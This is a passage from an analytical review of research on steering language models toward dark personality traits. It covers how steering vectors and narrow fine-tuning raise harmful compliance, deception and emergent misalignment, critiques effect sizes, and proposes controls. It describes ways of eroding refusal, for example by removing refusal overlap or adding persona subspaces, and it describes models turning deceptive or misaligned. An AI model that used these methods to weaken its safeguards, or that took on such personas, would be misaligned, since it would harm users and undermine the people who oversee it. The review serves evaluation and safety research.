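Here *B* is a direction that changes behaviour, *S* is one that changes self-report, and *β* sets the balance between them. The researchers then rescaled the result to a fixed length. With the plus sign, self-reports and behaviour moved in the same direction 91 per cent of the time. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions 69 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it sound more cautious while it takes bigger gambles.

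These results don't prove that models have two entirely separate systems. Deleting the relevant directions from the activations at every layer, rather than only from the vector, weakened the effects much more, so the later computation may overlap. The study also covers only one trait, in small models making one decision at a time. In people, too, scores on risk questionnaires correlate well with one another but only weakly with behavior in games, and behavior correlates poorly from one game to another.

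Still, the findings raise a problem for Berg and Lulla's study. Their features came from comparing dark and kind characters, so they most resemble the vectors from descriptions, which never changed behaviour in the risk study. Yet the features did raise the score on the 12 vignettes. Dark traits may work differently from risk-taking, or self-description may be more closely connected to choices in a 70-billion-parameter model. The vignettes may also be a form of self-report themselves, since they share the questionnaires' system prompt and rating scale. The features that Berg and Lulla chose by label raised the SD3 score but not the vignette score. This shows that the two tests can give different results, but not that the vignettes measure something other than self-report. Settling this would require a task in which the model makes a choice with clear payoffs and does not rate anything.

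### The effect size of 10.62

Berg and Lulla report that steering changed the vignette score with an effect size of *d* = 10.62. In psychology, 0.8 is conventionally a large effect, so this figure appears enormous. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups:

*d* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / 2)

The average rose from 1.38 to 2.15, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09. Dividing the increase of 0.77 by the combined standard deviation of about 0.07 gives roughly 11, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

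The denominator of the effect size here is the spread between five runs of one model on the same 12 questions, whereas in a study of people it is the spread between people. The published numbers are consistent with unsteered runs totaling 16, 16, 17, 17 and 17 points, so the runs probably differed by one point on one item. The effect size shows that five more runs would almost certainly give about the same result, but not that the change was large or that it would appear with different vignettes or in another model.

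| Condition, compared with no steering | Change in points | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by label | −0.05 | −1.55 |
| Contrastive features, dose 0.2 | +0.22 | 5.20 |
| Contrastive features, dose 0.4 | +0.77 | 10.62 |
| Machiavellian prompt | +3.45 | 106.89 |

The 0.05-point fall in the top row would be a very large effect by the conventions used in human studies. The prompt changed the score about 4.5 times as much as the higher dose of steering did, but its *d* is ten times as large because all five prompted runs gave the same average. A researcher could also raise *d* by making the model's answers less random. If the answers were fully repeatable, the denominator of *d* would be zero, and any difference would have an infinite effect size.

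Repeated runs of a model are a poor substitute for a sample of people. When Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled each model 20 times, its answers to a given question agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on average, even on questions that split people evenly.

Treating the vignettes as the sample is more useful, because an evaluator wants to know what would happen in other situations. Berg and Lulla give the change for six of the 12 vignettes: 2.00, 2.00, 1.60, 1.40, 0 and 0. The changes for the other six must add up to about 2.2 points. The standard deviation across vignettes is therefore at least about 0.75, the value if those six changed equally, which is ten times the spread between runs. The average change is at most about 1.0 standard deviations. Its 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 1.2 points, or wider if the six changes were unequal. Steering probably did raise the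 score in a way that would carry over to similar vignettes, but 12 vignettes allow only a rough estimate of how much.

The change can also be measured against the spread between models. In Lulla and colleagues' study, the Machiavellianism scores of the unmodified models had a standard deviation of 0.29. Berg and Lulla's steering raised Llama's score by 0.56, or about 1.9 of those standard deviations. The comparison would be precise only if both studies used exactly the same prompts.

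The fine-tuning study has a related problem. Lulla and colleagues pooled five runs from each of seven base models, so their spread includes differences between models. Their Machiavellian variants scored 1.49 points higher on Machiavellianism than the unmodified models, which gives a *d* of about 2.6. Berg and Lulla's steering raised the overall SD3 score by 0.75 points, yet its *d* is 10.09. The smaller change has the larger effect size because the two studies divide by different spreads.

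Pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is. If each model contributes *m* runs and the runs have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* results are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent ones. With five runs per model and a correlation of 0.9, the 35 runs of one kind of variant are worth 35 / 4.6, or fewer than eight. Contreras handled this by weighting 15 runs of each model so that together they counted as one observation. Lulla and colleagues' tests have no such correction. Their published degrees of freedom even imply 366 results, although 63 models with five runs each would give 315.

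### Two conflicting results on deception

Berg and Lulla found that steering made Llama more exploitative but no more deceptive, whereas Lulla and colleagues found that fine-tuned models lied more. Both teams used a sender-receiver game. The model sees how much each of two options would pay itself and another player, who cannot see the payoffs, and then sends that player a message recommending one. In three rounds, lying earns the model more at the other player's expense. In three others, telling the truth helps the other player at little or no cost to the model.

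| Variant | Lies, out of 3 | Honest messages, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellian | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissistic | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathic | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All three sets | 1.44 | 2.31 |

The variants trained on all three sets come closest to self-serving deception. They lied more when they benefited from it, and were almost as honest as before when lying gained them little or nothing. The narcissistic variants lied most, but they also sent fewer honest messages when they had little or nothing to gain by lying. Random choices would give 1.5 in both columns, so part of the change may be confusion in models that had become worse at following instructions.

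The increase is also uncertain. If we count each of the seven base models once and treat the published spread as the spread between models, the rise of 0.41 lies has a standard error of about 0.28, and the narcissistic variants' rise of 0.59 has a standard error of 0.35. Either rise could be due to chance. By the same calculation, the Machiavellian variants' increase in Machiavellianism (1.49, with a standard error of 0.30) is much larger than chance would be likely to produce. Comparing each variant with its own base model would be a more sensitive test, but it would require each model's lie counts.

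Lulla and colleagues describe deception as something the models never trained on. The models did not train on the game, but those given the Machiavellian training set were trained to reject the statement that there is no excuse for lying, and to endorse hiding one's real reasons unless revealing them is useful. Lying more after such training would require little generalization.

Berg and Lulla's game has a more basic fault. Llama gave identical answers in every condition, even under the Machiavellian prompt, which produced an average of 4.83 out of 5 on the vignettes. If all 12 vignettes were scored, that average means 58 of 60 possible points, so the two about deception must have received at least 8 of their 10 points between them. The model strongly endorsed deception in the vignettes but didn't change any of its answers in the game.

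Berg and Lulla's own checks suggest why. When they reversed the order of the messages, the model changed its numerical answer, which, as they say, rules out a bias toward one position. But when they exchanged the payoffs of A and B, the model still recommended B. Because it recommended B regardless of who profited, it wasn't choosing between truth and lies. When it was allowed to explain itself, its explanations described one outcome as better for it even in rounds where both options paid it the same. The game therefore could not have detected a change in honesty, and its result doesn't conflict with the fine-tuning result.

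The two vignettes about letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer are better evidence. Both scored 1.00 with and without steering, and the prompt shows that these scores could rise. The steering was also strong enough to change the answers to several other vignettes.

But 1.00 is the lowest possible score, whereas the four vignettes with the largest reported increases all started at 2.00. Suppose that steering adds 3 to the log-odds of a darker rating. A vignette that starts at even odds would then get the darker rating 95 per cent of the time. If the log-odds start at −7, the chance rises only from 0.1 to 1.8 per cent, and there is still an 83 per cent chance that ten answers (two vignettes in five runs) would all be 1. A vignette that starts at 1.00 can still show a change, since one feature raised the rating for ignoring bullying from 1.00 to 2.00. An evaluator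 could look for changes that the scores miss by measuring the probability of each rating, as Kocielnik and colleagues did in the risk study, instead of recording only the model's answer.

The result also depends on what counts as deception. Steering raised the rating for letting a profitable misunderstanding stand, which Berg and Lulla classify as exploitation. It also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which they classify as a moral dilemma. In both cases somebody benefits from another person's false belief, much as in the car case. The vignettes therefore support the narrower conclusion that steering had no visible effect on two kinds of dishonesty but made the model more accepting of some others.

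Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have hardened the model against deception because developers have put so much effort into truthfulness. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A short prompt changed both of the answers that steering had not. In the fine-tuning study, the original models told the profitable lie about a third of the time, even though they had all had safety training. The three steered features may also have little to do with fraud or blame, which would explain the result without any special protection. Berg and Lulla acknowledge that the cause could be a more general property of the model's architecture. It would help to steer a version of the model that has had no safety training. If the same features made that version more willing to hide the car's defect, at a dose that leaves the trained model's answer unchanged, the case for hardening would be much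 stronger.

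## Controls that separate the trait from general disruption

A model steered toward a dark trait may become more harmful for reasons unrelated to the trait, because many strong pushes on the activations can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Before evaluators attribute the harm to callousness or manipulation, they need to know how much harm comparable pushes cause.

### How steering weakens refusal

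A safety-trained model's activations differ in a fairly consistent way between harmful requests and harmless ones. Researchers average the activations for each kind of request and subtract one average from the other to get the refusal direction. Adding this direction makes a model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model more likely to comply. The cosine measures how far a steering vector *v* overlaps with the refusal direction *r*:

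cos(*v*, *r*) = (*v* · *r*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*r*‖)

A cosine of 1 between the steering vector and the refusal direction means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Adding a steering vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.2 moves the activations 2 units away from refusal, whatever the vector was meant to do.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The traits included self-awareness, sycophancy and openness, and none was directly about refusing. In the most striking example, the self-awareness vector raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 42 per cent.

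That example is far from typical. The researchers found that most changes were under 15 points when they sent the harmful requests unmodified. For the same Qwen model, the average change across all nine traits and all doses was only 3.3 points, up or down. It rose to between 15 and 21 points when they added simple attack prompts, so steering mostly made weak attacks work better.

The effect of steering toward a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made models comply with more harmful requests, but steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made them comply with fewer and also refuse more harmless ones. A model steered toward a hostile trait can therefore look safer if harmful compliance is the only measure.

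The overlap with refusal was a much better guide. Without attack prompts, the correlation between a vector's cosine and its effect on harmful compliance was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. The researchers then removed the overlap from each vector:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *r̂*) *r̂*

Here *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Removing this direction reduced the average effect by only 11 per cent in the smallest model and by 15 to 25 per cent in the others. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts which vectors do harm far better than it explains the harm. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers partly rebuild what they removed. An evaluator who removes this one direction and still sees harm can't conclude that the trait is responsible.

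Even a steering vector for formatting can increase a model's compliance with harmful requests. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made one by comparing questions with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. They made another, meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, from harmless requests. Both vectors increased harmful compliance, which reached nearly 99 per cent in some cases when the researchers also used automated attacks. They think that steering makes a model less likely to open with a refusal, and that an answer that begins helpfully tends to continue that way.

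Xiong and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors weakened refusal too. SAE features, the kind of direction that Berg and Lulla amplified, had the same effect.

### Not every push has this effect

Other experiments show that a steering vector's direction does matter. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* used vectors that captured how fine-tuning on insecure code had changed a model. In Qwen3.5-27B, such a vector raised the share of coherent harmful answers on one benchmark from zero to 23 per cent. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code produced no comparable increase.

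*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with three kinds of control. The first was a random vector of the same length. The second was computed from the same examples with their labels shuffled, so it came from the same text but no longer represented the trait. The third was a vector applied at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real one did. The real vectors changed the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls had effects near zero.

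A random vector is a lenient control, however. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, including the refusal direction. Vectors for real traits can overlap with refusal ten times as much. If a trait vector has a larger effect than random vectors of the same length, its length alone can't explain the result, but a vector for a quite different trait might have the same effect.

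*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example from steering models toward particular tasks. In a Llama model, the correct vector had an effect of 0.82, while four comparison vectors of the same length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the correct vector scored 0.54, higher than a random vector (0.18) but lower than three vectors for other purposes (0.61 to 0.67). An evaluator who had tested only the random vector would have wrongly concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the correct vector.

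### Removing the harm and keeping the trait

If steering damages refusal as a side effect, it should be possible to remove the damage and keep the trait. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried this with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They used an optimiser to find the best direction to remove, rather than using the standard refusal direction. The corrected vector had to keep the model refusing harmful requests, change its trait-related answers as little as possible, and cause no extra refusals of harmless requests.

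The table gives harmful compliance rates, averaged over the three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of attack).

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

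The corrected vectors kept 88 to 113 per cent of the intended effect on average, depending on the model. Most of the harm was therefore not necessary to these traits.

The two Qwen models ended up safer than without steering, so the correction did more than undo damage. Making the model refuse more than before could improve the optimiser's score, so the corrected vector may push toward refusal. The limits on side effects were also necessary. When the researchers dropped both limits in a test on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed.

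Dark traits may be harder to separate from harm, because callousness itself might lead a character to help with a harmful request. If correcting the damage to refusal removes the harm but leaves the trait scores high, that damage probably caused the harm. If the harm and the trait scores both fall, the result is ambiguous.

Li and Kasneci also found that reversing a vector did not reliably reverse its effect on safety. In the Qwen models, the harm came mostly from steering toward the trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering in either direction could cause harm. Under one automated attack, the strongest steering raised harmful compliance by 30 points in one direction and 24 in the other.

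### Berg and Lulla's moral dilemmas

Berg and Lulla found something similar in a larger Llama model. The table shows how often the model endorsed harm in congruent dilemmas, where the harm achieves little, and in incongruent ones, where it prevents something worse. The behavioural test is their set of 12 vignettes.

| Condition | Behavioural test (1 to 5) | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent |
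|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Dark features, dose 0.2 | 1.60 | 18% | 40% |
| Dark features, dose 0.4 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Features chosen by label, dose 0.4 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Dark features, dose −0.4 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

Each set has only ten dilemmas, each run five times, so one changed answer moves the rate by 2 points, and a dilemma that changes in all five runs moves it by 10. The congruent rates for the dark features and the features chosen by label differ by one answer out of 50.

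Harm endorsement doubled in the congruent dilemmas and nearly doubled in the incongruent ones under the negative dose, which should have reduced it by pushing the model away from the dark features. Berg and Lulla acknowledge this as an anomaly and conclude that the features do not give clean control in both directions.

We can use the two directions to make a rough estimate of how much of the increase came from the trait. Suppose that a push has one effect that reverses with its direction and another, from general disruption, that doesn't. If Δ₊ is the change from steering toward the trait and Δ₋ the change from steering away, then

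trait effect = (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 2  and  disruption = (Δ₊ + Δ₋) / 2

In the congruent dilemmas, steering toward the dark features raised endorsement by 28 points, and steering away from them raised it by 20. This gives a trait effect of 4 points and a disruption effect of 24. In the incongruent dilemmas, the effects are 7 and 23 points. Both trait effects are smaller than the change from a single dilemma's answer. The estimate assumes that the trait and disruption effects add together. It may understate the trait effect because endorsement could fall by at most 20 points, though that limit can't explain why endorsement rose when steering away from the dark features.

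The same calculation gives mixed results for the SD3. Machiavellianism rose by 0.56 with steering in one direction and fell by 0.36 in the other, as a real trait effect should. Narcissism rose by 0.36 when the researchers steered toward the dark features and by about 0.44 when they steered away, so its increase looks like general disruption.

Disruption could raise harm endorsement without affecting refusal. Two of the five ratings count as endorsement, so picking ratings at random would give a rate of 40 per cent. The negative dose produced rates of 40 and 36 per cent. If the five dilemmas that Berg and Lulla list as immune to steering never produced endorsement, the rate could not exceed 50 per cent. The features chosen by label reached 56 per cent, so at least three answers endorsed harm in those dilemmas.

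The congruent dilemmas may not be very good at distinguishing a dark character from a confused one. The prompted Machiavellian persona scored close to the maximum on the vignettes, yet it endorsed harm in these dilemmas exactly as often as the model steered away from darkness. Berg and Lulla suggest a less simple explanation, that steering changes the model's decisions more selectively than prompting. They base this partly on the lower rate of endorsement under prompting, 40 per cent against 48 with the dark features, which is a difference of four answers out of 50.

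Some evidence points the other way. When the researchers amplified one feature at a time, "disregard for societal expectations" left the congruent rate at 20 per cent, while "acting without consequences" raised it to 36 per cent. The latter also produced 50 per cent endorsement in the incongruent dilemmas, as much as all three features together. The effect therefore depended on which feature they amplified, although amplifying one feature is a smaller intervention than amplifying three.

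The vignettes are better evidence of a trait than the dilemmas. The vignette average rose with the dark features but not with the features chosen by label or the negative dose. The study did not test steering with random features, which would be the obvious next check.

### A cooperative persona that complied more than a dark one

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared prompting and steering with the same 25 personas. They described each persona by setting the Big Five traits to high, medium or low. Ten personas changed a single trait and ten combined several. The last five were Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, a composite of the three, and a neutral persona with every trait at medium.

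The researchers gave the models each persona in three ways. The first was a short system prompt listing adjectives, the second added five harmless sample exchanges to that prompt, and the third was steering. For steering, they built a vector for each Big Five trait from 200 pairs of sentences, scaled it to a length of 1 and added it at eight layers with a strength of 1. They reversed the vector to lower a trait and added vectors to combine traits. They then sent the models about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, such as violence, fraud and privacy, and a classifier judged whether each answer was unsafe.

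On Llama-3.1-8B, the most harmful persona under steering was a conscientious and agreeable one. This "conscientious cooperator" complied with 3.7 per cent of the harmful requests when prompted, about the same as the neutral persona's 3.3 per cent, and with 81.8 per cent when steered. The dark composite complied with 31.3 per cent when prompted and 66.2 per cent when steered.

The cooperator's lead was not due to stronger steering, because its combined vector was shorter than the dark composite's. The published cosines between the trait vectors imply that the cooperator's vector was about 1.7 times as long as a single trait vector, and the dark composite's was about 2.3 times as long.

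The single-trait personas show how much of the harm was not specific to the trait. In this table, each trait's two poles are the same vector with opposite signs.

| Trait | Harmful compliance, high pole | Harmful compliance, low pole | Cosine of high pole with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% | −0.090 |
| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% | −0.164 |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% | −0.025 |
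| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% | −0.105 |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% | +0.079 |

All ten rates are above the neutral persona's, and they average 52.8 per cent. Each vector appears with both signs, so the trait effects largely cancel in this average. Disruption accounts for an increase of about 50 points, by the same calculation used for the dilemmas.

For four of the five traits, the pole that pointed away from refusal was the more harmful one. The exception was extraversion, which overlapped very little with refusal. But overlap can't explain why low conscientiousness raised compliance to 29.5 per cent, since that vector pointed toward refusal. A vector of the same length can also leave refusal almost intact, as high neuroticism did, with compliance at 8.7 per cent.

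The cooperator's traits may partly explain its result. An agreeable, diligent assistant tries to do what people ask, and the steered answers were well organised and on topic. Harmful compliance can therefore rise because a model has become callous or eager to please, or because steering has damaged its ability to refuse. An evaluator cannot tell which of these happened from the compliance rate alone.

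### Whether the steering was simply too strong

Li, Yang and colleagues ran two tests on Llama to check whether their results could be explained by steering expressing the personas more strongly than the prompts did. In one, they steered the model toward five personas at doses from 0.25 to 2. At 0.25, average harmful compliance was 11.3 per cent, below the 17.3 per cent average for all the prompted personas, yet the five personas ranked in nearly the reverse of their order under prompting (rank correlation −0.90). At every dose, the cooperator was at least as harmful as a persona low in conscientiousness.

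Second, they looked for the steering dose that expressed the personas about as strongly as the prompts did. Another model rated how strongly the personas came through in answers to 50 everyday questions, and a dose of 1 gave the closest match on average across three personas. At that dose, the cooperator and the dark composite were both far more harmful under steering than under prompting. The careless persona was less harmful under steering, at 29.5 per cent against 41.4 per cent under prompting, so the comparison does not automatically make steering look more harmful.

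This check shows that the original dose was reasonable, but it adds no independent result. The matched dose was the one already used in the main experiment, and the steered answers involved no randomness, so the rerun was bound to give nearly the same numbers. The dose also matched only on average, and for the cooperator, a dose of 0.75 came closer. Two methods that produce a trait equally strongly may still disrupt the model to different degrees, which is the difference that matters here.

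### The other models and the dark profiles

The pattern on Llama did not carry over to the other standard models.

| Model | Neutral prompt | All personas, prompted | All personas, steered | Cooperator, steered | Dark composite, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% | 81.8% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
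| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Prompting was more dangerous than steering on the Gemma and Qwen models, but steering was more dangerous on Llama. A test that used only one method would therefore have missed the main weakness of at least one model. The prompted personas ranked similarly in all four models, and psychopathy was the most harmful on both Gemma and the larger Qwen.

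Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma and the larger Qwen resist this kind of steering. But the steering may have been too weak on these two models, because equal steering strengths are not comparable between models and the researchers matched the strength to the prompts only on Llama. Without evidence that the steered Gemma had taken on the personas, we can conclude little about its safety training from its low rates.

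The cooperator result appeared again in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. At a dose of 4, the cooperator complied with 60.0 per cent of the requests, the dark composite with 25.6 per cent and the neutral persona with 28.8 per cent. A second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed no clear pattern.

The study's dark personas are a weak test of the dark traits. The researchers translated each trait into a Big Five profile, following a 2008 study of people, and Machiavellianism and narcissism received the same profile: low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, high extraversion and medium openness. The two traits therefore had identical steering vectors and identical harm rates in every model, and only their prompts differed. The vectors did not specifically represent manipulation or grandiosity.

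The figures for psychopathy may also contain an error. Its steered rates match those of the "calm manipulator" persona in all four models, although the two profiles differ on three traits. The researchers may have applied the same vectors to both. The comparison between the cooperator and the dark personas only tests combinations of Big Five traits, so a vector built directly from manipulative or callous answers might behave differently.

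### A set of controls

These results suggest controls for any experiment that steers a model toward a dark trait. The evaluator should run each control on the same questions used to test the dark-trait vector.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | The size of the push explains the harm |
| The dark vector reversed | The harm appears whichever way the push points |
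| A benign trait at equal length | Any meaningful trait would do the same |
| The dark vector without its refusal overlap | The harm comes from suppressed refusal |
| A prompted dark persona | The test cannot detect the trait at all |
| Coherence and capability checks | The model is too damaged for its answers to mean much |

One random vector is not enough, because some random directions have larger effects than others. If the dark vector has no special effect, the chance that it beats all of *N* random vectors is 1 / (*N* + 1), which is 17 per cent with five vectors, about 5 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 99. In a study like Berg and Lulla's, the random control should consist of randomly chosen SAE features at the same dose, scaled so that the combined steering vector is as long as the dark one. Running all the dilemmas once with 20 such sets would require only 400 single-digit answers.

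The benign trait used as a control should be one that could plausibly increase compliance, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. If the control were a trait like neuroticism, the effect of almost any dark vector would look specific to the dark trait.

To correct for the overlap with refusal, the evaluator can first remove the standard refusal direction and, if harm remains, try removing a learned one, as Li and Kasneci did. The evaluator needs to measure the trait scores again after each removal, because it may have weakened the trait too.

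If the test uses ratings, the evaluator should also reverse the scale, so that 1 means endorsing harm and 5 means rejecting it. If a steered model keeps choosing 4 after the reversal, the vector has made that digit more likely regardless of what it means. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random ones under several answer formats. The average effect was 4.94 standardised units with the original answer labels and zero with the labels reversed.

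Evaluations need to score coherence separately from harm. In *Persona Non Grata*, some answers steered with the dark composite were garbled, and the classifier often counted such text as unsafe because it contained harmful fragments. At higher doses, incoherence can instead make a model look safer. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, the rate of coherent harmful answers peaked at 37 per cent at a dose of 2.5 and fell to zero once the output became incoherent.

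A capability test is useful here only if its score falls when a model's abilities are damaged. Li, Fastowski and colleagues used two standard tests to check that steering had left their models' abilities intact. Gemma-7B scored 22 per cent on MMLU before any steering. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so the test could not show a loss. On the other test, a set of factual questions, all four Qwen models scored the same to one decimal place with every vector as without one. Before relying on such a test, an evaluator can increase the steering strength until the model's writing visibly breaks down and check that the score falls.

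## Whether the tendency existed before the intervention

If a dark-trait vector outperforms every control, including random vectors, a benign trait and its own reverse, then its content matters. That result doesn't show whether the unsteered model had any tendency toward callousness. Lulla and colleagues conclude that such tendencies exist before steering. They describe dark personas as "latent and easily activated" in current models and speculate that safety training suppresses psychopathic ones without changing the structures that drive them.

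### Three explanations of a positive result

The intervention may have released a disposition that safety training had suppressed. It may instead have made the model play a character from its training text, or created behaviour that the model had no particular tendency to show before.

| Explanation | What the untouched model should contain | What the altered model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A direction for the trait, which the behaviour needs in order to appear | Turn dark after a smaller push than comparable harmless traits require |
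| Role-play | The same kind of direction, because writing the character requires one | Take on heroes and villains about equally easily, and answer like a model that plays the part on request |
| Creation | No usable direction | Behave badly near the training data and less so on unrelated questions |

Finding a direction for the trait in the unmodified model is evidence that the intervention did not create the tendency, but it does not show whether the intervention released an existing tendency or induced role-play. To distinguish these, an evaluator has to compare the dark trait with harmless ones, or the altered model with one asked to play the part. Creating a new tendency is mainly a possibility with fine-tuning, because a steering vector comes from the model's own activations, although strong steering can push the model into states it would not otherwise enter.

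### Emergent misalignment

The argument that interventions release an existing tendency began with an accidental finding. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The examples did not mention the flaws or any bad intent. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow data. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48.

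Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which they presented nearly the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The models must therefore have been responding to what the examples implied about the person writing the code.

Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes the feature as active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text. Amplifying the feature strengthens emergent misalignment, and suppressing it weakens the effect.

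Researchers at Anthropic have since proposed a general account of such findings, the persona selection model. In this account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Insecure code is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model toward that character. This account combines release with role-play, because the intervention releases a character the model learned from books and websites.

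### A subspace extracted before any harmful training

Wang and colleagues found their feature by examining how fine-tuning had changed the model. Nadaf instead extracted the relevant directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning it.

The model wrote answers under a neutral system prompt. It then read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sports), Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. Each set of directions defines a subspace, and the four subspaces overlapped at 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Most of the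 overlap lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

Nadaf saved the shared subspace before any harmful training and then tested it by removal and by addition. Removing it means replacing each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *V V*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *V* are the subspace's directions, at right angles to one another and scaled to length 1. This deletes whatever part of *h* lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Fine-tuning on harmful advice normally made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, counting only coherent answers as misaligned.

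| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.5% misaligned |
| Removed only after fine-tuning | 36% less misalignment | No reduction |
| Added to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | None misaligned |

When Nadaf added the subspace to the untouched model in increasing amounts, misalignment rose from zero through 0.3, 5.6 and 19.8 per cent to 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of the answers stayed coherent. This produced the same kind of behaviour as the harmful fine-tuning without any training, which is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something the model already had rather than creating the tendency from scratch.

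The removal result of zero is hard to interpret because the model also stopped giving the reckless advice it was being trained on. Its score for that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf acknowledges that removal may have deleted the model's ability to represent any bad character. The random subspace had the same number of directions but may have carried much less of the model's normal activity, so removing it was probably a milder intervention.

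Nadaf also failed to reproduce Betley and colleagues' control in this model's answers. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers, and the same code with the educational framing gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The expected difference appeared only when Nadaf used a more sensitive measure, which calculated how much the first training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The insecure version raised it more than the educational version in 69 per cent of the groups of questions, but the gap was only about 7 per cent of the effect the two versions shared. By a related measure, ordinary chat data had a stronger effect in the same direction than insecure code did.

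### How early the direction forms

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through safety training, so Nadaf could not tell whether the subspace came from the original training text or from later stages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues addressed this question using OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during training. They could already extract an "evil" persona vector after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the initial training to predict text. Vectors from such early copies still steered the finished assistant, although they pointed in a noticeably different direction from later ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3). They found a similar pattern in Apertus-8B.

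Safety training reduced the effect of the evil vector but did not eliminate it. Most of the drop came when the developers trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The previous step, in which they trained it to imitate good answers, had not reduced the effect.

These results fit the idea that safety training reduces a tendency that existed before it, but the role-play explanation predicts them equally well. A model at such an early stage has no assistant character that could be secretly evil. To extract the vector, Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex does with a neighbour's wallet. The representation that forms early is therefore of a kind of person in a text.

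### The training method matters

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code in two ways and found that the rate of misaligned answers depended on the method. It was 3.4 per cent with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 0.3 per cent with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. If the tendency had already existed before fine-tuning, we might expect any reasonable way of training on the same data to bring it out.

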